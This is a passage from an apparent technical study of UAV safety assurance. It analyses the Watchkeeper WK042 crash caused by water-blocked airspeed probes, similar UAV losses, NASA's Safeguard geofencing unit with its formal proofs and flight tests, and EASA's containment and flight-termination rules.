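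The crew's reference cards linked the four-sensor warning to uncontrollable pitch oscillations, according to the Defence Safety Authority. The panel could not establish where the statement came from, but believed it had been carried over from Hermes 450 documents.

### What triggers the protection

Envelope protection on Watchkeeper consists of three programmed responses:

| Trigger | Starts | Ends | Throttle |
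|---|---|---|---|
| Low airspeed | Less than 1 m/s above stall speed | More than 3 m/s above stall speed | Fully open |
| High angle of attack | Above 10° | Between 0° and 7° | Fully open |
| Low angle of attack | Below −8° | Between 0° and 7° | Idle |

The computer also commands a nearly level pitch of 0 or 3 degrees. WK042 had a stall speed of 43 knots at its weight that morning, so the low-airspeed response would start at about 45 knots and end at about 49. While any of the three responses is active, the aircraft accepts no commands from the ground, so an operator's order to climb can't interrupt a stall recovery.

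WK042 had separate stall triggers for airspeed and angle of attack, but from 11:00:47 until the crash both depended on the same airspeed. Having two triggers therefore did not safeguard against a bad airspeed measurement. During that time the computer was using an estimated angle of attack, which it calculates from the aircraft's weight, vertical acceleration and airspeed. A wing needs a smaller angle at higher speed to produce the same lift, so a falsely high airspeed makes the estimated angle falsely low.

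### The flight

WK042 took off at 10:07 and climbed through cloud to look for ice, but its sensors never reported any. The first caution about lost sensor redundancy came at 10:39 and cleared after 14 seconds. At about 10:50, at 8,800 feet, the reported wind reached the 45-knot limit and the crew began to descend. The sensor cautions resumed at 10:56. Envelope protection first activated at 11:02, for one second. During the steep descent that followed, the aircraft probably exceeded its maximum speed by 5 to 15 knots.

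At about 11:05, near 3,400 feet, WK042 began to pitch up and down. It gained and lost about 200 feet in each cycle, which lasted 27 seconds on average. Between then and 11:15 the protection activated another 33 or 34 times (the panel's charts differ), or about three times for every two cycles.

The crew could not get the aircraft to descend further. They kept it over the sea by sending it to one point after another, which the panel considered the safest option. The commands and activations came so close together that the panel could not work out which commands the computer had accepted.

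The computer first disqualified all four sensors at 11:11:43, and did so three more times, once for 49 seconds. At 11:12:58 a caution showed that the left tail surface was not in the position the computer had commanded. The caution cleared at 11:14:59, just before the crew lost the aircraft. WK042 rolled about 12 degrees to the right, then dropped its left wing past 70 degrees (the permitted maximum is 25) and lost height rapidly. The panel calculated that the aircraft's airspeed had fallen below 43 knots.

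### How the panel showed that the airspeed was false

Searchers never found the aircraft, only a few pieces that washed ashore. The flight computer, which held the full record, stayed on the seabed, so the panel had to work from the data the ground station had received. That data contained four readings a second and no values from individual pressure sensors.

Elbit and Thales first suspected the weather, because the recorded wind had changed from 37 knots to 53, and swung by more than 70 degrees, within 27 seconds just after 11:00. A gust like that might have damaged the tail. But Watchkeeper's computer calculates wind by comparing the aircraft's movement through the air with its movement over the ground, so a false airspeed produces a false wind. The Met Office's reconstruction of the weather indicated that such a change was highly improbable, and the panel found no sign of one on local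 weather radar.

The flight data also showed airspeed increasing as the nose rose and the engine slowed. This was physically impossible, since airspeed should have dropped, so the pitch, engine speed or airspeed readings had to be wrong. At other times, the recorded airspeed jumped sharply up or down. The panel accepted the pitch readings because the two inertial units agreed and the aircraft's height changed consistently with them. It accepted the engine readings because nothing indicated a throttle fault, and so concluded that the airspeed readings were wrong. Static pressure had changed with satellite-derived height as expected, so the error had to be in total pressure.

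Finally, the panel calculated the airspeed without using the probes. It took the aircraft's velocity over the ground from satellite positions and subtracted the wind velocity estimated from weather radar. It put the mean wind during the last minutes of the flight between 16 and 19 metres per second, with 95% confidence.

That range is about 6 knots wide, and the low-airspeed protection starts only 2 knots above the stall, so the calculation can't show exactly how far below 43 knots the aircraft was. But the dropped wing and sudden loss of height are what a stall would produce, and they came when the calculated speed was lowest.

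### From a wet probe to a stall

The panel concluded that water had very likely blocked the probes. WK042 had flown for a long time in cloud, then through sleet and rain. Droplets can enter the open end of a pitot tube. Heaters evaporate them near the tip, but the vapour can condense in colder parts further back. Larger aircraft can carry stronger heaters. Helicopters commonly have water traps that mechanics drain on the ground, but Watchkeeper had none.

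A blocked probe gives a false airspeed because it holds the total pressure constant while the static pressure changes with height. At 43 knots the dynamic pressure is only about 300 pascals. If the aircraft climbs 10 metres near 3,400 feet, static pressure drops by about 109 pascals, the apparent dynamic pressure rises to 409 pascals, and the reading rises to 50 knots. The effect is this large because Watchkeeper flies slowly. Over a 200-foot climb, the error would be more than twice the true dynamic pressure.

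This causes the oscillations. If the reading is slightly too high, the computer reduces power and raises the nose to slow down. The aircraft climbs, which raises the reading further, so the computer keeps slowing an aircraft that is already slow. Then the water shifts, or the computer rejects the bad reading, and the airspeed value it uses suddenly drops. The computer adds power and lowers the nose. If the water has settled again by then, the reading falls too far during the descent, and the cycle starts again in the opposite direction.

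The stall protection used the same airspeed readings. It sometimes activated when the aircraft was not close to a stall, because the recorded speed was too low, and sometimes did nothing when the aircraft was close to one, because the recorded speed was too high. Failing to activate was the dangerous error. In the last cycle, the true speed fell below the stall speed while the recorded speed remained well above it, so the computer neither opened the throttle nor lowered the nose.

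The panel concluded that the thirty-odd activations had little or no effect on the oscillations and were not a factor in the accident. The activations often ended before the aircraft had reached the commanded pitch.

The designers' simulations showed that a stuck tail surface could also make the aircraft pitch up and down. The panel thought it highly likely that the left surface had stuck or been damaged a few minutes before the end of the flight, and could not rule out that this contributed to the loss of control. But this would not explain the false airspeed, which had begun well before, so the panel settled on a stall caused by false airspeed as the most likely cause.

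### Code, requirements, sensors and hazard assessment

The aircraft crashed even though the software for the protection function met its specification and nobody found a coding error. The panel checked every activation against the trigger conditions and concluded that the protection had responded correctly to the data it had.

The case is less clear for the software that processed the pressure readings. The panel studied a January 2016 flight by a Watchkeeper with the same air-data software. Some readings met a Thales technical note's criteria for disqualification, yet the computer kept using them. The designers found extra conditions in the logic that Thales had not known about, and assured the Ministry of Defence that the system was "functioning as designed". That may well be true, but it is the designers' own assurance, and nobody could examine WK042's computer.

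Even if the code was right, the gap in the note mattered because Thales had written the note to describe the air-data system for the safety case. People were therefore judging the aircraft's safety from an incomplete description of how it chose its airspeed reading. The panel also found that the designers' UK staff did not always understand the algorithms for rejecting bad sensors, so it was partly unknown how well those algorithms protected the aircraft.

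The requirement to average all four sensors was a different kind of mistake. A tester could supply four bad readings, check that the output was their average, and record a pass with full coverage of that code, without discovering that the average was unsafe to fly on. The bank limiter in the previous section uses a fixed limit when no valid airspeed is available, but Watchkeeper had no comparable fallback.

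One possible fallback is to hold a level attitude and a fixed power setting, as a pilot would by hand. This might not have saved WK042. A fallback triggered by the four-sensor warning would have started late, because the computer first disqualified all four sensors more than six minutes after the oscillations began. By the end, the tail may not have been working either.

Another approach is to estimate airspeed from other measurements. The panel built an algorithm that used satellite tracking and magnetic heading, and showed with Watchkeeper flight data that the idea could work. This doesn't show that the problem was solved, because a fallback would need to be accurate close to the stall. But the panel thought the designers could produce a certifiable solution within the aircraft's limits on size, weight and power.

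The averaging rule rested on the designers' belief that both probes were very unlikely to block at once, and that the software could cope with one blocked probe. They left out water traps for the same reason. Using two designs of probe helps, since they block and clear differently, but both fly through the same rain, so their failures are not independent.

Earlier flights had given reasons to doubt the assumption. In July 2012 a Watchkeeper repeatedly levelled off during a climb. The panel traced this to a moving blockage in one probe and found no evidence that the computer had disqualified that probe's readings. The designers later changed the disqualification limits, and with the new limits the software rejected bad readings on the January 2016 flight. On that flight, however, both probes went wrong together for a short time. This simultaneous fault was too brief to do harm or to be much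 of a test.

The assumption passed from the hazard assessment into the operating limits. The flight permit advised caution in rain of 8 millimetres an hour or more, and recommended leaving heavy rain if the probes kept malfunctioning. The crew had no instrument to measure the rain around the aircraft. Less than 5 millimetres an hour fell in the area that day, and WK042 was within all its environmental limits when it crashed. The panel concluded that the designers may have overestimated the aircraft's ability to fly in cloud and rain, and listed this as a contributory factor.

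These mistakes reinforced one another. If both probes can't realistically block together, averaging their readings is a reasonable last resort and long flights in cloud are acceptable. A reviewer who accepted that assumption and looked only at the averaging rule would have had little reason to object. One part of the hazard assessment did work, because the trial's risk assessment required the crew to fly over the sea, and the stalled aircraft fell where there was nobody to hit.

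### The standard behind the software

The Defence Safety Authority identifies the flight computer's software as Safety Integrity Level 3, where 4 is the highest. The levels come from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, not an aviation one. Assessors were also comparing the software build that WK042 carried with level B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, but had not finished.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority had reservations about the earlier build, which the Army was already flying. In 2013 it gave that design only "limited assurance", the second-lowest of four grades. It asked for the risk from a lack of rigorous independent evaluation to be understood and reduced. In 2014 it was still concerned about independence and about how much the case relied on evidence of process. WK042 had no certification of its own and flew under a test permit. The panel did not consider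 the certification process a factor in the loss.

WK042 is imperfect evidence against DO-178 because the software had not completed the level B assessment, so the accident can't show what a completed one would have missed. Tracing the code to its requirements should have exposed the undocumented conditions in the sensor logic. If the averaging rule was a derived requirement, the developers would also have had to send it to the safety team.

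But the safety team would still have needed to ask whether the probes were independent and what the aircraft should do when rain blocks both. Those questions belong to system design and safety assessment, not to level B work on the software.

### The X200 and other Watchkeeper losses

Two years later, a much smaller UAV crashed in a similar way. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Collision with terrain involving an Insitu ScanEagle X200 unmanned aircraft system (UAS)* (2019) describes a survey flight in Queensland that lasted less than four minutes. Grease and rubber from a sealing ring had partly blocked the pitot system of the X200, which weighs about 23 kilograms. The autopilot's target airspeed was 53 knots, but soon after launch the airspeed reading reached 70, so the autopilot raised the nose sharply to slow down, and the aircraft stalled.

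The X200 recovered by itself after losing 579 feet, then pitched up and down as WK042 had done. It stalled again and lost 778 feet before recovering. The third stall began only 591 feet above the ground, and the aircraft crashed about nine seconds later. Neither recovery could correct the false airspeed that caused the stalls, so the aircraft went back to flying on it each time.

Unlike the Watchkeeper crew, the X200's pilots had an emergency procedure for false airspeed readings that switched the autopilot to other control rules. But the pilot flying was still working through the checklists when the aircraft stalled a second time.

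There had also been signs before launch. The airspeed reading crept up during a pressure test and was slow to return to normal afterwards. A pilot remarked on the slow return, but the crew did not recognise what it meant. The ground station's self-check then showed another anomaly while the crew were outside at a briefing, but the alert was no longer on the screen when they came back. The fault started in the assembly of the camera turret, and the aircraft was able to take off with it because the software was not required to keep such an alert visible until someone cleared it. In response, the manufacturer introduced new procedures and updated the software to raise an alarm.

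Watchkeeper also crashed for other reasons. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) covers an accident on 24 March 2017, seven weeks after WK042 was lost over the same bay. In this accident, a back-up failed. Redundancy depends on the spare working when the main system stops, which is a different weakness from two probes blocking together.

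The inquiries into both 2017 losses were ordered to look for similarities with WK031 and WK006, two Watchkeepers that crashed earlier. In those accidents the landing logic detected a touchdown that had not happened. That error resembles WK042 more closely than the failed back-up does. A response that suits an aircraft on the runway can be disastrous a few metres above it, so the landing rule is safe only if the computer can reliably tell whether the aircraft has landed.

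The same dependence on a sensor caused two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS function pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. It originally used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so one false reading could trigger it repeatedly, as happened in both crashes. Unlike Watchkeeper's protection, which failed to act in a real stall, MCAS acted when the aircraft was not stalling. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Had Boeing classified it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor.

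## NASA's Safeguard: a geofence built to be assured

Safeguard is a small electronic unit that keeps a UAV inside a permitted area. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia flew the first prototype in 2015. The unit can cut power to the motors if the UAV comes too close to a boundary. Its designers wanted a geofence that would keep working after the autopilot failed, so it has its own position sensors, processor and battery. Watchkeeper's stall protection, by contrast, relied on the same false airspeed as the rest of the flight computer.

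### Why NASA built a separate unit

On most commercial UAVs, the geofence is a routine inside the autopilot and uses its sensors, processor and operating system. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that an autopilot failure can therefore disable the geofence too. Most of these autopilots don't meet aviation standards, and nobody knows how reliable their geofences are.

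Suppose, for illustration, that an autopilot heads out of bounds once in 10,000 flight hours and the geofence fails to stop it one time in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the UAV escapes once in ten million hours. If one autopilot failure in five also disables the geofence because of something the two share, the UAV escapes about once in 50,000 hours, 200 times as often.

Dill and colleagues illustrate the hazard with a US Navy incident. On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a helicopter UAV, lost its radio link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. Its software should have flown it back to base. Instead it veered northwest, away from the base, and entered restricted airspace around Washington, as FlightGlobal (2010) reported. The Register (2010) quotes a Navy captain who put the distance at 23 miles. The operators restored the link by moving to another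 ground control station. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the aircraft was then about 40 miles from the capital and returned to the field about 20 minutes after losing contact.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure. The news reports don't mention a geofence on the Fire Scout, so we can't conclude from the incident that one would have failed. But a geofence inside the same flight software would have depended on the program that malfunctioned. The Navy also noted that its Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident. By the 3/T rule for service history, that record supported only a claim of fewer than one such failure in about 330 hours.

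In their 2016 design paper, *SAFEGUARD*, Dill, Young and Hayhurst begin by asserting that losing a UAV is not in itself a catastrophe, because nobody is on board. They also assert that if a UAV reliably stays where a crash would hurt almost nobody, the standards for the rest of the aircraft can be much simpler. The operator could then use a cheap, uncertified autopilot, with a simple assured unit limiting what it can do.

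This makes nearly the whole safety case depend on the geofence. Earlier NASA studies of crop work and rural cargo delivery had classed a failure to stay within bounds as catastrophic. Safeguard therefore needed evidence closer to what airliner software requires than to what a hobby autopilot has.

### Deciding whether the UAV is inside

Before a flight, the operator loads one stay-in polygon and any number of stay-out polygons, each with a floor and a ceiling. A polygon can have any shape as long as it closes and its edges don't cross.

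Safeguard checks its position against each polygon by ray casting, which counts the edges that a line from the UAV crosses and takes an odd number to mean "inside". In a common version, the line runs due east from the UAV's position (x, y). An edge with ends at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) crosses that line if one end is north of the UAV and the other is not, and if

x₁ + (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁) > x

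The left side is the point where the edge reaches the UAV's latitude, so the test asks whether that point lies to the east.

The line may run exactly through a corner where one edge comes up from the south and the next continues north. A program that counted both edges would get an even number of crossings and report a UAV inside the polygon as outside. The first condition prevents this by treating a corner exactly level with the UAV as "not north", so only the upper edge meets the condition and the program counts one crossing.

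Safeguard's second method uses winding numbers. It can be pictured as an observer at the UAV's position who turns to watch someone walk once around the boundary. The observer turns through a full circle if the UAV is inside, while the left and right turns cancel out if it is outside. Using two methods gives some protection against an error in either one, but both use the same position and polygon, so a mistake in those would affect both.

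### The three boundaries

A UAV that has lost power keeps moving until it hits the ground, so Safeguard has to act before the UAV reaches the boundary. It uses three boundaries for each region. The hard boundary is the one the operator loaded, which the UAV must never cross. The terminate boundary lies a distance ε inside the hard boundary (or outside it, for a stay-out region), where ε is the farthest the UAV could travel after power is cut. The warning boundary lies on the same side, at a distance ρε from the hard boundary, where the operator chooses ρ > 1.

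For a multirotor in level flight at speed v and height h, the simplest estimate treats the fall like that of a stone thrown horizontally:

ε = v·√(2h/g)

A UAV flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 60 metres takes 3.5 seconds to fall, so ε is about 52 metres. With ρ = 1.5, the warning comes about 79 metres from the hard boundary. These figures ignore drag and wind.

Both lines move during the flight. If the UAV slows to 5 metres per second at the same height, ε shrinks to about 17 metres and the UAV may fly much closer to the edge. Fast, high flight leaves less usable airspace. In a square field 100 metres across, no point is at least 52 metres from every edge, so the example UAV couldn't fly there at 15 metres per second.

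The warning gives the autopilot a chance to save the aircraft. If the UAV holds a constant speed, the time between the warning and termination is (ρ − 1)·√(2h/g), whatever that speed is. In the example, this is about 1.7 seconds. To stop in the 26 metres between the two lines, the UAV would have to slow at about 4.3 metres per second squared, which a multirotor can do by tilting back about 24 degrees. An autopilot could brake in time, but a remote pilot on a delayed link probably couldn't. At a height of 10 metres the interval drops to 0.7 seconds, so a low-flying UAV needs a larger ρ.

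Leaving out drag is cautious in still air, because drag shortens the horizontal distance a UAV travels as it falls, but in a strong wind it can underestimate that distance. The two multirotors that NASA later dropped reached a falling speed of about 16 or 17 metres per second. With falling speed limited to 17 metres per second, a fall from 60 metres takes about 4.7 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds without drag. If the example UAV were drifting with a 15-metre-per-second wind, the air would not slow it horizontally, and it would land about 71 metres away, well past the hard boundary. The formula also gives ε = 0 for a hovering UAV, even though a gust could carry it over the boundary.

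Safeguard's calculation is more detailed than the formula. The 2016 version used the UAV's position, velocity, attitude, mass, wing area, and lift and drag figures. It did not yet account for wind, and the designers suggested either assuming a worst-case wind from the forecast or grounding the UAV when the wind exceeded some limit.

Fixed-wing UAVs need a different way to end the flight, because they glide. One that travels ten metres forward for each metre of height lost could glide 600 metres from a height of 60 metres. Dill, Young and Hayhurst therefore propose driving the ailerons to opposite extremes and the rudder to its limit, so that the aircraft comes down quickly. Stall and envelope protection exist to prevent such a manoeuvre, so the command must reach the control surfaces without going through the autopilot. The designers call this a challenge and don't claim to have solved it.

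The operator also has to decide in advance whether cutting power is acceptable. It may be acceptable over an empty field, but a parachute might be better near people. A parachute needs a larger ε, though, because the UAV drifts with the wind as it descends. A UAV that descends at 5 metres per second from 60 metres takes 12 seconds to land, and a wind of 7 metres per second would carry it 84 metres in that time.

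### What the proof covers

NASA's engineers wrote mathematical specifications of Safeguard's main functions in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a language with a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof a person builds. A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including polygon shapes nobody thought to test, whereas a test checks the code on only one input. Young, Dill and colleagues report in *SAFEGUARD*, their 2017 paper on the test results, that the work in PVS revealed such problem cases, which the engineers then addressed.

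The proofs don't cover the whole geofence. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues say the engineers proved many of the core sub-functions correct, including the one that decides whether a ray crosses an edge. The engineers did not prove that counting crossings always gives the right answer. That would probably require the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The theorem is hard to prove formally, but others have done it.

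The proofs are also about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so they round after nearly every operation. A program that stored longitude in degrees as a 32-bit number could only represent positions about 70 centimetres apart east to west at NASA Langley. Using 64-bit numbers would reduce the spacing to about a millionth of a millimetre but would not eliminate rounding. If the UAV is almost exactly on an edge, rounding can move the calculated crossing point from just east of the UAV to just west of it. The code then counts one crossing fewer than the specification and reports the UAV as outside when it is inside.

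NASA's engineers checked for this by running the specification and the code on the same 100,000 cases, made up of 200 test points for each of 500 polygons. To run the specification, they had to supply approximate versions of functions such as the square root, which a computer can't calculate exactly. The specification and the code didn't have to agree every time, but wherever they disagreed about a point, the engineers checked that it lay very close to an edge.

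That criterion is sensible because a disagreement in the middle of a field would mean that the code was wrong, while a disagreement of a millimetre at the edge hardly matters when the position is uncertain by metres and the UAV should have lost power long before reaching it. But the check covers only a sample of cases and proves nothing about the rest. In an earlier test, a million random points were classified correctly against one stay-in and three stay-out regions. Random points are a weak test of edges, though, because in a square 100 metres across, only about 40 of a million evenly spread points would fall within a millimetre inside the boundary.

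People also have to check that the code matches the specification. Most functions have the same name in both, so a reviewer can compare the two versions side by side. This gives Safeguard the traceability needed for assurance, from requirement to specification to code, and it is practical because the program is small. But the reviewer compares them by eye and can miss an error.

NASA's *TECHNOLOGY TRANSFER OPPORTUNITY* (2022), a notice to possible licensees, says the design "has been formally verified to guarantee detection of possible perimeter violations". Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues are more careful and call complete formal assurance "elusive".

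### The software process and the boundary data

The developers wrote Safeguard's software to NASA's Class B standard, which applies to mission-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft. They had to document requirements, assess risk, and carry out extensive verification and quality checks. Few research prototypes are developed this rigorously. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe the work as similar but not identical to what DO-178C requires, and they don't claim compliance at any level. An applicant who wanted to certify Safeguard would therefore have to find the differences and either do the missing work or justify leaving it out.

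The polygons need separate evidence that they are correct, because correct code will still enforce a wrong boundary. An error of 0.001 degrees in one corner's latitude moves that corner 111 metres, more than the warning distance in the example. Safeguard's designers took their rules for this data from DO-200B and related standards for airport maps, terrain and obstacles.

DO-200B has three assurance levels for data. The designers assumed the strictest, level 1, which corresponds to software at level A or B. The level indicates how confident the user can be that the data wasn't corrupted in storage or transmission. It doesn't show that the surveyor measured the fence correctly, because the standard treats accuracy as a separate quality, along with resolution, traceability to the source, timeliness, completeness and format. An intact file could still omit a new building, which would be a failure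 of timeliness or completeness.

Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues left the detailed methods for reaching level 1 to a later publication. They expected the methods to depend on whether the operator surveys the boundary or an authorised service supplies it. An operator who types in the corners before a flight has to supply the same evidence as a professional data provider, and that may be the harder part for a small company.

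### Flight tests with warnings and landings

Young and colleagues describe two sets of flights at NASA Langley. In the first, a multirotor flew back and forth across one edge of a rectangle above a street while Safeguard recorded its commands, but nothing acted on them. The engineers compared the record with the flight path and found no false alarms and no missed boundaries. As designed, the warning distance varied with the UAV's approach speed. Young and colleagues don't give the number of crossings, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the result.

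In the second set, an eight-rotor UAV flew along another street at 30 metres and 8 metres per second. The stay-out regions covered buildings and road intersections, and the engineers deliberately planned a route through one of the intersections. They programmed the autopilot to stop and back away, or "bounce", when it received a warning. The UAV bounced three times. It approached more slowly after the first bounce, so the later warnings came closer to the stay-out region.

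The engineers then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warning and flew on. Safeguard sent its terminate signal at the terminate boundary, and the UAV landed without entering the region.

This tested the decision to end the flight but not the resulting fall, because the terminate signal started an automatic landing to save the aircraft. A landing needs working motors and a working flight controller. Either could have failed in a real fly-away, so the design calls for a separate mechanism to cut the power.

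### Two flights that ended with a power cut

*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes later tests of the full sequence and covers 48 flights lasting four hours in total. The team connected Safeguard to a cutter that uses a small explosive charge to sever the motor power cable. At first, the terminate signal only switched a light in six flights and cut a wire that powered nothing in two. The team then let it cut the real cable on two multirotors.

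On the first of these flights, the Tarot X6 surged upward when the operator switched it from manual to automatic control. It then went into an emergency landing mode and came down without holding its position. The wind carried it toward the western boundary while the safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the UAV crashed inside the boundary. The engineers had meant to fly it at a different boundary later, so Safeguard had responded to an unplanned loss of control, the situation it was built for.

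The second UAV, a DJI S1000, followed the plan. It flew a search pattern and then headed for the boundary, where Safeguard cut its power at a height of nearly 30 metres and it fell into a net. NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight* describes the UAV as damaged but possibly repairable.

Both UAVs travelled farther than a calculation without drag or wind predicts:

| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
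|---|---|---|
| Height at power cut | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Ground speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Wind, roughly in the direction of travel | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Distance without drag or wind | about 11 m | about 12 m |
| Extra distance travelled | 6.14 m | 3.10 m |

The Tarot travelled over 50% farther than the simple formula predicts, and the DJI about 25% farther. Geuther and colleagues attribute the difference to wind, drag and the lift that the propellers still produced as they spun down. The Tarot figure is an estimate, because the impact cut the power to Safeguard before it had saved the data from the last part of the fall. The team extended the recorded curve to the ground and checked the result against photographs.

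In addition to the simple formula, the version of Safeguard in these tests allowed for a sudden acceleration lasting 0.55 seconds and for position errors, and it included a small margin along the polygon's edges. The engineers had set the optional fixed landing buffer to zero. For the Tarot, they had entered a horizontal acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, but matching the fall would have required 4. The UAV still came down inside the boundary, perhaps because of the other allowances. For the DJI, they had entered 4, though 2 would have been enough.

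The team concluded that the acceleration settings should not be used to allow for wind, and proposed a 10-metre landing buffer instead. Averaged over the two falls, the UAV drifted about 0.57 metres per knot of wind from a height of 30 metres, or 8.6 metres in a 15-knot wind. A simulation that varied wind and drag gave a maximum total distance of 22.5 metres, about 10 metres more than the simple calculation. The two methods agree well, but both were fitted to the same two falls, and the simulation assumed a steady fall that neither UAV had reached at the start. The buffer applies only to similar UAVs at up to 30 metres and 5 metres per second. These flights did not test the fixed-wing case.

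### Hardware and position data

The prototypes used off-the-shelf hardware, and Dill, Young and Hayhurst had no reliability estimates for several of the parts. A year later, Young and colleagues wrote that little work had gone into making the hardware rugged. The software evidence can't support a failure rate for the whole unit, because the unit fails if its processor stops, even when the software is correct. Certification would need separate evidence for the electronics, under DO-254 where it applies, and for the cable cutter.

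Safeguard depends on position more than on any other input. Buildings can reflect or block satellite signals, and someone can jam or imitate them. During the 2020 tests, moving the antennas from a tray under the UAV to its upper deck reduced the position errors several-fold, with no change to the software.

At start-up, Safeguard prevents take-off by reporting a violation until it has enough evidence that the UAV is in a permitted place. In flight, the 2020 version read two GPS sources and ended the flight if either failed or they disagreed too much. Watchkeeper's computer, by contrast, kept using the average of four sensors after it had rejected them all.

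With that choice, a sensor fault can bring down a UAV that is inside its permitted area. The designers can accept this because they assume that a crash there hurts nobody. If people are in the area, a false termination could be catastrophic, and safety assessors would have to weigh it against an escape, as they weigh a needless dive against a stall.

Comparing two GPS sources also won't catch an error that affects both. A reflected or false signal could shift both readings by a similar amount, just as rain blocked both of Watchkeeper's probes. The designers therefore allowed for a second positioning system that doesn't use satellites. For their tests they chose Locata, a network of ground transmitters, which works only where the transmitters have been installed. In 2016 they knew of no alternative that was reliable enough and available everywhere. The proofs about polygons therefore hold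 for the position Safeguard is given, which may differ from the UAV's actual position.

### Safeguard since 2019

*Assured geo-containment system for unmanned aircraft* (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, 2019), a US patent granted to NASA in November 2019, describes the design. NASA then planned a competition for August 2020 in which small businesses would fly UAVs carrying Safeguard over a simulated disaster area. The 2020 closeout report contains no competition results. The site had moved from a stadium to a larger speedway, and the team had not flown tests with the new boundary. The team was still planning further flights to check the proposed settings.

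Four of the inventors named on the Safeguard patent later co-wrote *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022), which presents an onboard system for the broader problem of managing risk during a small UAV's flight.

NASA offered Safeguard to companies for licensing in March 2022. It repeated the offer in April 2024, with replies due a year later (NASA, 2024), so it was still looking for licensees eight years after the first design paper. The notices don't show whether any company has since taken a licence or built a version that a regulator could certify.

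## European rules for keeping UAVs out of forbidden airspace

Europe has two different rules about boundaries. Containment, under paragraph 2511 of EASA's Light-UAS requirements, applies to operations that go through SORA and requires evidence that the UAV will not leave its permitted volume. Geo-awareness, under Regulation (EU) 2019/945, applies to UAVs sold for the open category, where no authority approves the individual flight. It requires the UAV to warn its pilot about a forbidden zone but does not require it to stay out.

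A separate unit like Safeguard could therefore be very useful to operators under the containment rule, but the geo-awareness rule gives manufacturers no reason to fit one.

### The volumes around a flight

SORA divides the space around an operation into nested volumes. From the middle outwards, they look like this:

```
|<------- operational volume ------->|
|                  |                 |                 |
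| flight geography |   contingency   |   ground risk   |  adjacent
|                  |     volume      |     buffer      |    area
|                  |                 |                 |
|  planned flight  |  UAV turns back |  UAV comes down |  no entry
```

The flight geography is where the operator plans to fly. If the UAV strays into the contingency volume, the pilot or the autopilot tries to bring it back. If the UAV still leaves the operational volume, the operator has to end the flight at once, and the UAV should hit the ground within the ground risk buffer. In these terms, Safeguard's terminate boundary would lie at the outer edge of the operational volume, and its hard boundary at the outer edge of the buffer.

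### What Light-UAS.2511 demands

EASA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022) gives the wording of the paragraph. In every operation, no probable failure may take the UAV outside the operational volume. Further demands apply when the adjacent area or airspace carries a significantly higher risk than the place where the UAV is meant to fly, as it would for a UAV that surveys crops next to a town. This is enhanced containment, and it has three parts:

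- The probability of leaving the operational volume must be acceptable, given the risk that an escape would pose.
- No single failure, whether in the UAV or in an external system that supports it, may take the UAV beyond the ground risk buffer.
- Where an error in software or electronic hardware could directly take the UAV beyond the buffer, the developers must have used a standard or method that EASA accepts.

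The single-failure demand covers parts that break, and the development demand covers errors, which EASA keeps separate here as it does under Light-UAS.2510.

An ordinary geofence has trouble with both, because it shares the autopilot's faults. Since an error almost anywhere in the autopilot could make the UAV fly away, the developers would have to assure nearly all of it. Few makers of small UAVs could afford that.

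### How a termination system carries the burden

Several manufacturers had applied to EASA with a simpler idea, a flight termination system. This separate device ends the flight when triggered manually or automatically, usually by cutting power to the motors. EASA's 2022 method is based on such a device. It lets an operator at SAIL I or II declare compliance to the national authority without EASA examining the design.

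The argument for SAIL II multiplies three numbers:

10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

A SAIL II operation should lose control of the UAV less than once in 100 flight hours. EASA assumes that at most about one in ten of these losses of control takes the UAV out of the operational volume, because most end in a crash inside it. The termination system should then fail to act less than one time in 100. With these figures, the UAV gets past the buffer less than once in 100,000 flight hours.

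The first number usually comes from the SAIL itself, because an operator at SAIL II can get approval without measuring it. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) does give a test method, in which 300 representative flight hours without a loss of control support SAIL II with 95% confidence. This matches the 3/T rule for service history. The factor of ten is also a general assumption, for UAVs whose design no one has analysed. It seems reasonable for a multirotor that drops when a motor stops, but less safe for a stable fixed-wing aircraft that keeps flying straight when its autopilot freezes.

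EASA states the third number as a failure rate per flight hour, then uses it as the chance that the system doesn't work when needed. The two are equal only if the system has run for one hour since someone last checked it. EASA asks for a check before the first flight of the day at each site. If the system fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour and the UAV flies for eight hours after that check, the chance that the system has already failed rises to about 8% by the end and averages about 4% over the day. The escape rate would then be about four in 100,000 hours. EASA also wants the pilot to be able to see when the system is unavailable, which shortens the time that a fault goes unnoticed if the indicator can detect it.

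### Segregation

As in the earlier fault tree, multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the termination system fails independently of the autopilot. EASA therefore requires the system to be segregated from the flight controls. If a person on the ground triggers it, it needs its own transmitter, receiver and frequency band. If it triggers automatically, its position data must come from a different system than the one the UAV uses in normal flight.

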